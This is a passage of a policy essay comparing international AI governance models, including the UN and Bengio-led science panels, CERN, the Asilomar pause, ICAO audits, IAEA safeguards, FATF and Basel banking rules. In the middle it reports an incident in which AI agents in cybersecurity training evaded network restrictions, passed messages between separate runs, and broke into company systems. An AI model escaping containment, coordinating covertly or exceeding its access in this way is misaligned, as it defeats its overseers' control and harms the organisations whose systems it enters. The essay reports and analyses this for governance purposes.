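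The case for separating scientific review from enforcement is stronger for an international body than for a national regulator. If a panel's finding that a model can help make a biological weapon automatically kept that model off the market, the developer and its government would dispute both the finding and the panel's membership. Developers might also share less with scientists who could punish them. National drug regulators manage to combine review with enforcement, but they work under a single government that can demand evidence, and an international panel would not.

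Even the scientific work may be too much for one institution. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the requirements of this work conflict. Including every country builds political support but takes time. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies hold. They recommend a broad UN report every few years, with governments closely involved, and a separate yearly report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The two teams could share advisers, but having one organisation run both might make the yearly report slower and less independent. A drawback of separate reports is that they could contradict each other, and governments could then quote whichever they preferred.

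### The case for many bodies

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further than Roberts and colleagues by treating the untidiness as an advantage. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route traffic around a broken connection. Meta, Microsoft and Google fund one or both of the think tanks behind the essay. The think tanks say donors did not influence it, but these companies would have more to fear from a strong central regulator than from a loose network.

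**Experiment.** The case for letting developers try different rules also applies to governments and international bodies, since many bodies can try more rules than one can. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that overlapping jurisdictions should sooner find rules that suit local conditions. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) offers some evidence of this, reporting that regional forums representing 62% of the world economy are pursuing shared safety outcomes in ways that suit local needs.

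One objection to experimenting with different rules is that a failed experiment may hurt people who had no say in it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports decentralised governance by citing Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and water, where governments, communities and private users managed shared resources together. Fishermen who overfish soon see their own catch shrink, but a country with weak rules on biological risks might notice nothing until an epidemic had spread abroad. It is therefore much safer to experiment with testing methods than with thresholds for the most serious risks.

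**Resilience.** If its members can replace each other, a network fails only when all of them do, whereas a central body can fail all at once. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 10% chance of failing. If any one of them can do the whole job, the chance that nobody does it is 1 in 100,000. If each does a different and necessary part, the chance that something goes undone is 41%. Members of today's network can replace each other more easily for some tasks than for others. Several state institutes can test a model for hacking skill, but only a few bodies can keep a model off a market. The institutes also share a weakness, because they mostly depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.

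**Resistance to capture.** Roberts and colleagues think that an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would be easier to capture than the original, because technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it. *From Firms to Computation* argues that spreading vetoes among many bodies makes central manipulation harder. But spreading vetoes mainly protects against a company that wants to impose a bad rule everywhere. A company that wants to avoid a good rule may need only one friendly body, whose certificate it can show to customers. Large companies, unlike their critics, can also afford to attend every forum, and OpenAI nearly does.

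**Separate bodies avoid lock-in.** If a central body adopts a bad standard early, everyone is stuck with it. This is probably the best of the four arguments, given how quickly the newest models overtook the Zero Energy test. But bad ideas can also spread between separate bodies. Cihon and colleagues trace the habit of setting targets and timetables from a treaty on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol, then to Kyoto and the pledges under Paris, though no central body required it. A central body can also plan for its own mistakes with expiry dates, regular renegotiation, or modules that members can replace one at a time.

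As with the developers' own frameworks, variety is more useful in tests and safeguards than in definitions. It is also of little use in accreditation, where ten different schemes would mostly cause confusion.

### The 2020 predictions

The 2020 paper's safest forecast, that governance would remain fragmented, has come true. Guey and colleagues cite a study of more than a hundred institutions that found no hierarchy among them and only a weak division of labour. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they had little interest in an ambitious new structure and little money for one.

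Cihon and colleagues also expected fragmentation to exclude those with fewer resources. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, cites its 2024 estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. The count must leave out UNESCO's Recommendation, which nearly every state adopted. But several of these initiatives restricted their membership, so many countries were absent because nobody had invited them. A single body would solve that only if it were more open than the initiatives it replaced.

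Powerful states have also resisted limits on military AI, as expected. A UN expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 but still hasn't agreed on definitions. Chesterman observes that the states most able to use such weapons tend to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

The paper was right that small groups could move faster, but it focused more on the risk of rigid institutions than of flimsy ones. Within about six months in 2023, governments and companies produced the G7's Hiroshima process, voluntary commitments at the White House, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. By contrast, governments agreed to create the UN's scientific panel in 2024, and it first met in July 2026. Yet within two years of Bletchley, Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes, and the next big summit was about "action" instead of safety, though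 many attendees thought it was closer to a trade show.

Creating a new forum is the most ambitious form of forum shopping. Guey and colleagues interpret China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an example of dissatisfied states building institutions to challenge existing ones. It is still unclear whether this leads to weaker rules or only gives states more meetings to choose from.

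In 2020 Cihon and colleagues proposed judging the fragmented system by whether its rules conflict, whether its members cooperate, and whether it fills gaps. By 2026 the record was mixed. ISO, the IEC and the ITU were coordinating, and the state testing institutes had shared guidance. Some rules conflicted, since the EU could not simply adopt ISO's management standard for the AI Act. The system has done worst at filling gaps. The 2020 paper named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and human-level AI as problems that international law did not clearly cover, and neither has binding global rules today. When AI hacking became urgent in 2026, the United States set up its own voluntary scheme with a classified test.

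The 2020 paper contains less about the companies themselves. Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote it, returned to the subject in a 2025 book, where he still declines to recommend a single blueprint. In a review of the book, Chesterman objects that it dwells on how institutions fit together even though a handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it. States still have some control, most obviously through American limits on chip exports, but they use it inconsistently. The Biden administration restricted exports of some advanced models' weights in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

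*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises a different objection. It accepts overlapping institutions as an adequate description of how commercial AI is governed, but argues that strategic AI belongs to opposed security blocs with incompatible aims. This overstates the conflict, since neither bloc would gain from an AI-assisted epidemic. But both objections suggest that a new body would benefit more from permission to inspect the models of the US and Chinese governments and a few companies than from a hundred more signatures.

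## What can AI borrow from international scientific institutions?

Anyone who inspects frontier models needs agreed science to work from, and scientists have organised across borders before. Climate scientists summarise the evidence for governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, physicists share a laboratory at CERN, and in the 1970s biologists paused some of their own experiments until they could agree on safety rules. AI now has two panels that resemble the climate panel. A shared laboratory or a voluntary pause would be much harder to arrange, because private companies own most of the computing power and employ most of the people who build frontier models.

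### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no research of its own. Its unpaid authors read what other scientists have published and judge how certain the findings are. Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses among the nominees.

For the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts commented on a first draft, and experts and governments commented on a second. The authors had to respond to about 78,000 comments, and the IPCC published their responses.

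Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, by consensus. A single government that objects can delay approval, but the authors can refuse any wording that the full report doesn't support. Delegates accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them.

A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute that sentence at the next climate negotiation. But the approval process also lets governments cut what embarrasses them. In 2014 delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Giving governments a say over the text also doesn't guarantee that they will stay, since the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC.

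An assessment takes six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. AI moves too fast for such a cycle. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN created, cites evidence that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. It would grow three- to eightfold in one year, so even an annual report would soon be out of date.

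### Two panels for AI

The countries that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley in England commissioned the older of the AI panels, which writes the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the text.

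The 2026 edition, published in February, sorts risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society. It found too little data to tell whether AI's hacking skills have helped attackers or defenders more, according to *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the 2026 edition favours layering several safeguards, such as tests for dangerous abilities and incident reporting. The edition does not recommend specific policies. At a summit session that month, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio picked out the rise of AI agents as a key new risk because they can work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet.

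The UN's panel has a wider remit, which is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, and no nationality may hold more than two, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their financial and professional interests. They cannot set rules or enforce standards, and the UN cannot review or veto their findings.

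The consensus did not extend to the appointments. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the 40 names in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour. Two countries abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese members. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

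| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Governments' part in choosing people | Nominate authors and elect the bureau that selects them | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments' part in the text | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | No approval | No approval |
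| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |

The UN panel published its Preliminary Report in July, four months after it first met. The panel found, as others had, that developers largely write their own safety tests and thresholds, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. In 2025 about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, and 15% was in China. The panel also listed dozens of existing rules and codes for AI but found little evidence about whether they work, which should worry supporters of a new standards body as much as its opponents.

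The panel's members agreed only broadly on the text, and none had to endorse every point. Because their mandate excludes military AI, they left out autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse where it has a military side. Governments probably care more about these topics than about most of what the panel covered.

Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same UN resolution had created. The meeting was open to every member state and to companies, researchers and campaigners. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued there that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (Johnson) reports that Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would test systems for child safety before children could use them.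 More than 20 countries backed a network to build AI skills in poorer states. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. Its next session is due in New York in May 2027.

The panel's first emergency came sooner. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests evaded network restrictions, passed messages between supposedly separate runs, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. On 21 September the panel published a short brief on the incident. It found that the three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. According to the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control or make recommendations,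 though it reviewed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage comparable risks.

Two months is very fast for an international scientific body. Part of the reason is that the brief went out unedited, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also had no right to inspect the systems itself. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, and earlier research.

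### Can one panel do everything?

In 2024, after an expert workshop, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution or process could produce global scientific agreement on AI's risks. They recommended two reports instead, and both now exist. They envisioned the UN's report as a slow one shaped by governments, but it comes out every year and no government approves its text. According to Oweke, developing countries asked for a modest way for governments to guide the UN panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed.

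Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientist-led report under the UN, fearing it would dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The first fear looks exaggerated so far. Although the Preliminary Report covers topics from farming to the survival of minority languages, the panel devoted its first brief entirely to loss of control.

The fear about legitimacy is harder to judge. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on the day the brief appeared, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Governments must have negotiated this declaration beforehand, so the brief can hardly have caused it, though the Hugging Face incident may have prompted both. The Center for AI Safety's *The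 US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that President Trump told the General Assembly that same month that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Requiring line-by-line approval of the brief would probably not have changed the US position, given that the United States is leaving the IPCC, and might have prevented the brief from being published.

The 2024 conclusion holds for a single process, which cannot be quick, thoroughly reviewed and acceptable to every government at once. It holds less clearly for an institution, which can run a fast process beside a slower one, as the UN panel does with its briefs and annual reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had recommended a similar arrangement, in which working groups would report every six months and publish extra papers on urgent subjects.

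The two panels are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's Preliminary Report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its claims. Sharing experts, as Pouget and colleagues recommended, makes the panels less likely to contradict each other, but governments should not count their agreement as two separate confirmations. The International AI Safety Report also still depends on a British government institute. Pouget and colleagues had suggested moving it to a permanent home, such as the OECD, the network of testing institutes or the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies.

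Neither panel has found a way to get evidence that companies keep private. By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. These members may know more than they can disclose, and other governments may wonder whose interests they serve. More government involvement would not give either panel access to the companies' evidence.

The scientists agree about some things much more than others. When the brief came out, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". A standards body could use the panels' findings to decide what to test,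 but not to decide how much risk is too much, partly because that depends on the extrapolation and partly because it is a political choice.

Open review is the most useful IPCC practice that the AI panels could still adopt. If they published every comment on a draft of the annual report with the authors' reply, a government could see whether its objections had been considered fairly, without gaining the power to delete a sentence.

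### CERN

A panel can only summarise existing research, whereas CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists to do research that no single member could afford. Twelve European countries founded it by treaty in 1954, when many of their best physicists were leaving for America. It now has 25 members.

CERN's members pay according to national income, and each has one vote in the governing council. Most of the money goes into one site, where CERN runs the accelerators. Thousands of visiting physicists use them but stay on the payroll of their own universities, which also help build the detectors. Under its treaty, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results.

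CERN's members can share everything because the Higgs boson is useless as a weapon and can't be sold. No company wanted to build a rival accelerator, so physicists who wanted to work at the highest energies had nowhere better to go. Politics still affects CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

### Proposals for a CERN for AI

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different projects. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would do only safety research. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, mentioned CERN in 2025 when announcing shared computing centres for Europe's companies and scientists.

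The most detailed recent plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), calls for a competitor to American and Chinese AI developers. It proposes that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money and computing power to reach the frontier alone, build frontier models together. Otherwise, it argues, these countries must either depend on American and Chinese systems, whose owners could cut off access, or use less AI and fall behind.

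The partnership would have a few core facilities. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and their rights to use the models might depend on how much they put in. Managers would have enough freedom to decide quickly. The Blueprint describes CERN's proportional contributions as a useful framework but notes that no multinational project has ever built frontier AI. CERN also took 14 years to switch on its largest accelerator after approving it, which is not encouraging.

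Pooling makes economic sense because training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or 20, so countries that share the cost each pay less. But the Blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The 2028 cluster alone would cost more than ten times CERN's annual budget. The Blueprint warns that these projections are uncertain, and some people in the industry expect much higher figures.

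In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000, almost 14 times as many. Europe planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, which together could reach about half that American total, but American companies are expanding too. The chips would mostly come from American suppliers, so a project meant to end its members' dependence on the United States would need American permission to begin.

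The talent figures are also less promising than they sound. The Blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but that includes anyone born elsewhere, even if they now work for an American company. Some might go home for a good salary and a worthwhile mission, but CERN never had to outbid a technology company for its staff.

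The partnership also could not publish as freely as CERN does. Under the Blueprint, members would share research findings with each other but protect industrial secrets, because frontier developers rely on secrecy more than on patents. The Blueprint also lists stronger military capabilities as a benefit, and CERN's treaty would forbid pursuing them. Airbus, which the Blueprint also mentions, is a better comparison. Several European governments backed Airbus so they would not have to buy every airliner from America, and nobody expects it to publish its designs.

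The Blueprint rejects the idea that countries could simply use open-weight models, because security agencies may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. It gives the lag between open-weight and closed models as more than six months in one place and only three in another. If the lag is closer to three months and companies keep releasing such models, many governments will find it hard to justify spending billions to catch up.

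A laboratory that studied only safety would be closer to CERN in spirit. Rival countries would lose little by publishing better ways to detect deception in a model or test its hacking skill, and a standards body could turn those methods into requirements. The laboratory could begin with open-weight models and wouldn't have to match anybody's largest training run. Eventually it would also need the best closed models, and unlike CERN, it would have to ask private companies for access to what it studies.

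### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

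About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, with levels ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. For riskier work, they also wanted scientists to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

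The conference had no authority over anyone. Its recommendations became binding because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, wrote them into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval, the NIH took away some of his funding, even though he had treated them in Italy and Israel. Private companies could ignore the guidelines unless they took federal money, but most said they would follow them.

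The organisers of the Asilomar conference invited some lawyers and journalists but hardly anyone to speak for laboratory workers or the public, and they kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a group of residents examined them. The residents eventually let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, which suggests that the scientists had had little to fear from consulting the public. Omitting weapons was more serious, because Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret programme to make weapons with the same techniques.

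The NIH began relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to stop research, though it gives little reason to think that stopping prevented a disaster.

### Why AI researchers have not done the same

AI developers have borrowed the idea of containment levels from biological laboratories. Anthropic modelled the tiers in its first safety policy, published in 2023, on biosafety levels. A pause has proved much harder to arrange. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio and Elon Musk, signed a letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, but no leading developer stopped.

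The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had several advantages over AI companies. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on public grants, so a few months' delay cost them little money. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. A biologist who broke the pause would also have gained little, because the main reward for the experiment came from publishing it, which would have exposed the breach. An AI company can train a model in secret and earn money from it without publishing anything.

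Berg's group could also say exactly which experiments they meant. No comparable list exists for AI, where the same training run may make a model better at both programming and hacking. Laboratory containment is also difficult to copy. A weakened bacterium dies outside its dish, but OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment by finding flaws in it, and a more capable model would presumably find more.

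In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an appeal closer to Berg's letter. He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies could coordinate on safety standards, which the university biologists who agreed to delay an experiment had not needed. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, because an agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from new rivals.

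AI also lacks a funder like the NIH, which could punish a researcher in California for what he did in Italy. Control over the supply of chips is probably the nearest substitute. The UN panel notes that single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain, including Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in advanced manufacturing and ASML in chipmaking machines. If the governments that oversee these companies let them sell only to developers that followed agreed safety rules, the rules would apply to nearly every frontier developer. But the United States and a few allies would then hold the power that the NIH held over its grantees, and China would have another reason to speed up its effort to make its own advanced chips.

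## What can AI borrow from aviation, nuclear and financial oversight?

Governments already refuse flights, nuclear fuel and banking services to countries that break international rules, and they might one day refuse chips to reckless AI developers. AI oversight could probably borrow most from aviation, where an international body checks how well each government supervises its airlines and other governments decide how to respond when that supervision is weak. However, this system took half a century to build, and it restrains the most powerful countries least, which in AI are the countries that build frontier models.

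### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Fifty-two states signed its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in December 1944, and ICAO came into being in April 1947, after 26 of them had ratified the treaty. Its rules fill 19 annexes to the convention, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation.

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, and typically takes about two years to adopt a new one. Technical experts draft the text, governments and international organisations review it, and ICAO's council of 36 states adopts it by a two-thirds vote, as Poland's Civil Aviation Authority explains. A state may depart from a standard but must notify ICAO.

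A country that meets the standards gets its certificates recognized abroad. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* reproduces the rule that states must accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crew if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum. Without this rule, an airliner might need a separate certificate from every country on its route.

For decades ICAO mostly relied on its members' assurances that they met its minimum standards. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by planning a programme to judge whether foreign regulators followed ICAO standards, according to an FAA order. ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* traces its own audits to a 1992 resolution and a first stage in 1996. ICAO made the audits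 mandatory in January 1999, and FlightGlobal reported about six years later that the system had only just acquired "teeth".

ICAO audits governments and never airlines. Its auditors work through standard questions about whether the regulator has the legal powers it needs, employs qualified inspectors and makes sure that airlines fix their problems. ICAO calculates a score from the answers:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

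In an ICAO safety audit, a country with 450 satisfactory answers out of 600 would score 75%. Because every question counts equally, a country could score well despite one dangerous gap. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, a "significant safety concern", when a state lets an airline or airport operate below minimum safety standards, creating an immediate risk, and sends the details to every member. By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

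ICAO cannot ground airlines, so other governments impose the penalties. In 2019, the FAA announced that Costa Rica's regulator had failed its assessment, which meant the country's airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. The European Union can go further and ban all of a country's airlines if its regulator falls short, under the rules in the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) counts 154 banned airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with failing regulators.

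Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) gives the example of Britain stopping all its flights to Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in 2015 after a Russian airliner that had just left the airport there crashed in the Sinai desert.

Countries that fail an ICAO audit can get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. But the EU's ban on Kyrgyz airlines lasted almost 20 years. The EU lifted it only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

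Two statistics give only weak evidence that the audits make flying safer. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites as evidence that 90% of the countries the FAA rates now meet ICAO standards. But the FAA rates only countries whose airlines serve the American market or want to, and these have the strongest reasons to improve. Trager and colleagues note that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. But ICAO did not exist in 1944 and audited nobody until the 1990s, and aircraft were becoming much safer for other reasons.

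When countries recognize each other's safety approvals, a trusted regulator's mistakes can also spread. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and other countries largely accepted the result. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software that pilots knew little about was part of the cause. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. For AI, the trusted regulator would often be American too, and its testers would depend on the developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing.

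### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Most of its authority to inspect comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

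Inspectors treat plutonium and uranium rather as an auditor treats cash:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 107 kg, then 3 kg is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so this loss would probably not cause alarm. But a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without anyone being sure that any was missing. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and samples.

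The International Atomic Energy Agency's accounts of nuclear material cover only what a country declares. In the 1980s Iraq passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme, which the agency uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice, but countries may decline.

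The agency also began to consider evidence from national intelligence services. According to Trager and colleagues, it persuaded governments to share secrets by letting few staff see the material, requiring them to sign confidentiality agreements, and punishing leaks. An AI body could copy these precautions if governments wanted to warn it about a dangerous model without revealing how they knew.

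When a country breaks its commitments, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration, and the board referred the case the next year. The Council only urged North Korea to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

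Despite these failures, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s. The agency shares the credit with military alliances and with suppliers that refused to sell sensitive equipment.

Offering access in exchange for restraint appeals to people who want poorer countries to support AI rules. Ho and colleagues suggest offering AI technology or computing power to states that take part. Nuclear suppliers learned the danger of such a bargain in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-designed reactor meant for peaceful research. Reactor fuel usually needs much more work before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a user might misuse a general-purpose AI model just by changing the request. Countries that can download a strong open-weight model for free also have less reason to accept restrictions in exchange for one.

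The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and they keep their weapons programmes closed to inspectors. An AI agency that exempted the leading AI powers in the same way would be unable to require inspections in the United States or China.

### Money laundering

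The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at a summit in Paris in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has no treaty and instead issues 40 recommendations to governments, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the recommendations, most of them through regional bodies.

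Officials from other countries check a country's compliance by reading its laws, visiting, and interviewing regulators, police and bankers. They give one set of marks for how well the laws match the recommendations and another for 11 practical outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers. An AI body should also mark laws and outcomes separately, because a government can easily pass a law requiring safety tests and then employ nobody to enforce it.

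FATF places countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and they agree to a timetable for reform. It puts the worst on a "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea. It asks governments to make their banks treat blacklisted countries with extra caution or restrict business with them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that even grey-listing reduces the foreign capital entering a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

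Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell, since criminals hide it. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, although Estonia and Denmark had both undergone international reviews.

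Large countries also get gentler treatment in practice. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on who really owns a company, but FATF has never put it on the grey list. The threat of listing puts pressure on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them, but few banks could do without dollars.

### Bank capital

Brookings offers the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as another model for AI, but wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed. After 2008 the committee wrote new rules, known as Basel III. The mistake suggests that governments built a working institution during a crisis, when they were using one whose members had cooperated for more than 30 years.

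The committee's standards have no legal force. Central banks and regulators agree on them, and each country then writes them into its own law. The first big standard, in 1988, required a bank to have capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Loans to companies counted in full, so €100 million of them required €8 million of capital, while the same amount in mortgages counted for half and required €4 million.

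National supervisors check banks and can block their dividends or revoke their licences. Since 2012, teams from other countries have also checked whether each Basel Committee member's rules match the committee's standard. In 2014 one team rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The rating embarrassed the EU but carried no formal penalty. A country with poor supervision can lose more when its banks want to expand abroad, since American law generally bars a foreign bank from opening a branch unless its home authority supervises the whole group.

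The Basel banking rules are a good precedent for getting non-binding rules into national law, but a poor one for letting companies measure their own risk. The second version, Basel II, let big banks calculate their capital needs with their own models. In July 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock won approval for its models, concluded that it had capital to spare and announced a bigger dividend. By September its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing that suddenly became unavailable, a danger the capital rules barely covered. A developer's test for biological risk could likewise be quite accurate without measuring whether its AI agents will break out of a test environment.

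### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked for Microsoft, combined parts of these systems into a proposal called "jurisdictional certification". It covers civilian AI only, and it works like this:

1. A group of countries agrees on minimum safety rules and founds an International AI Organization. A few countries can start and others can join later.
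2. Each member writes the rules into its own law and gives a national regulator the job of enforcing them.
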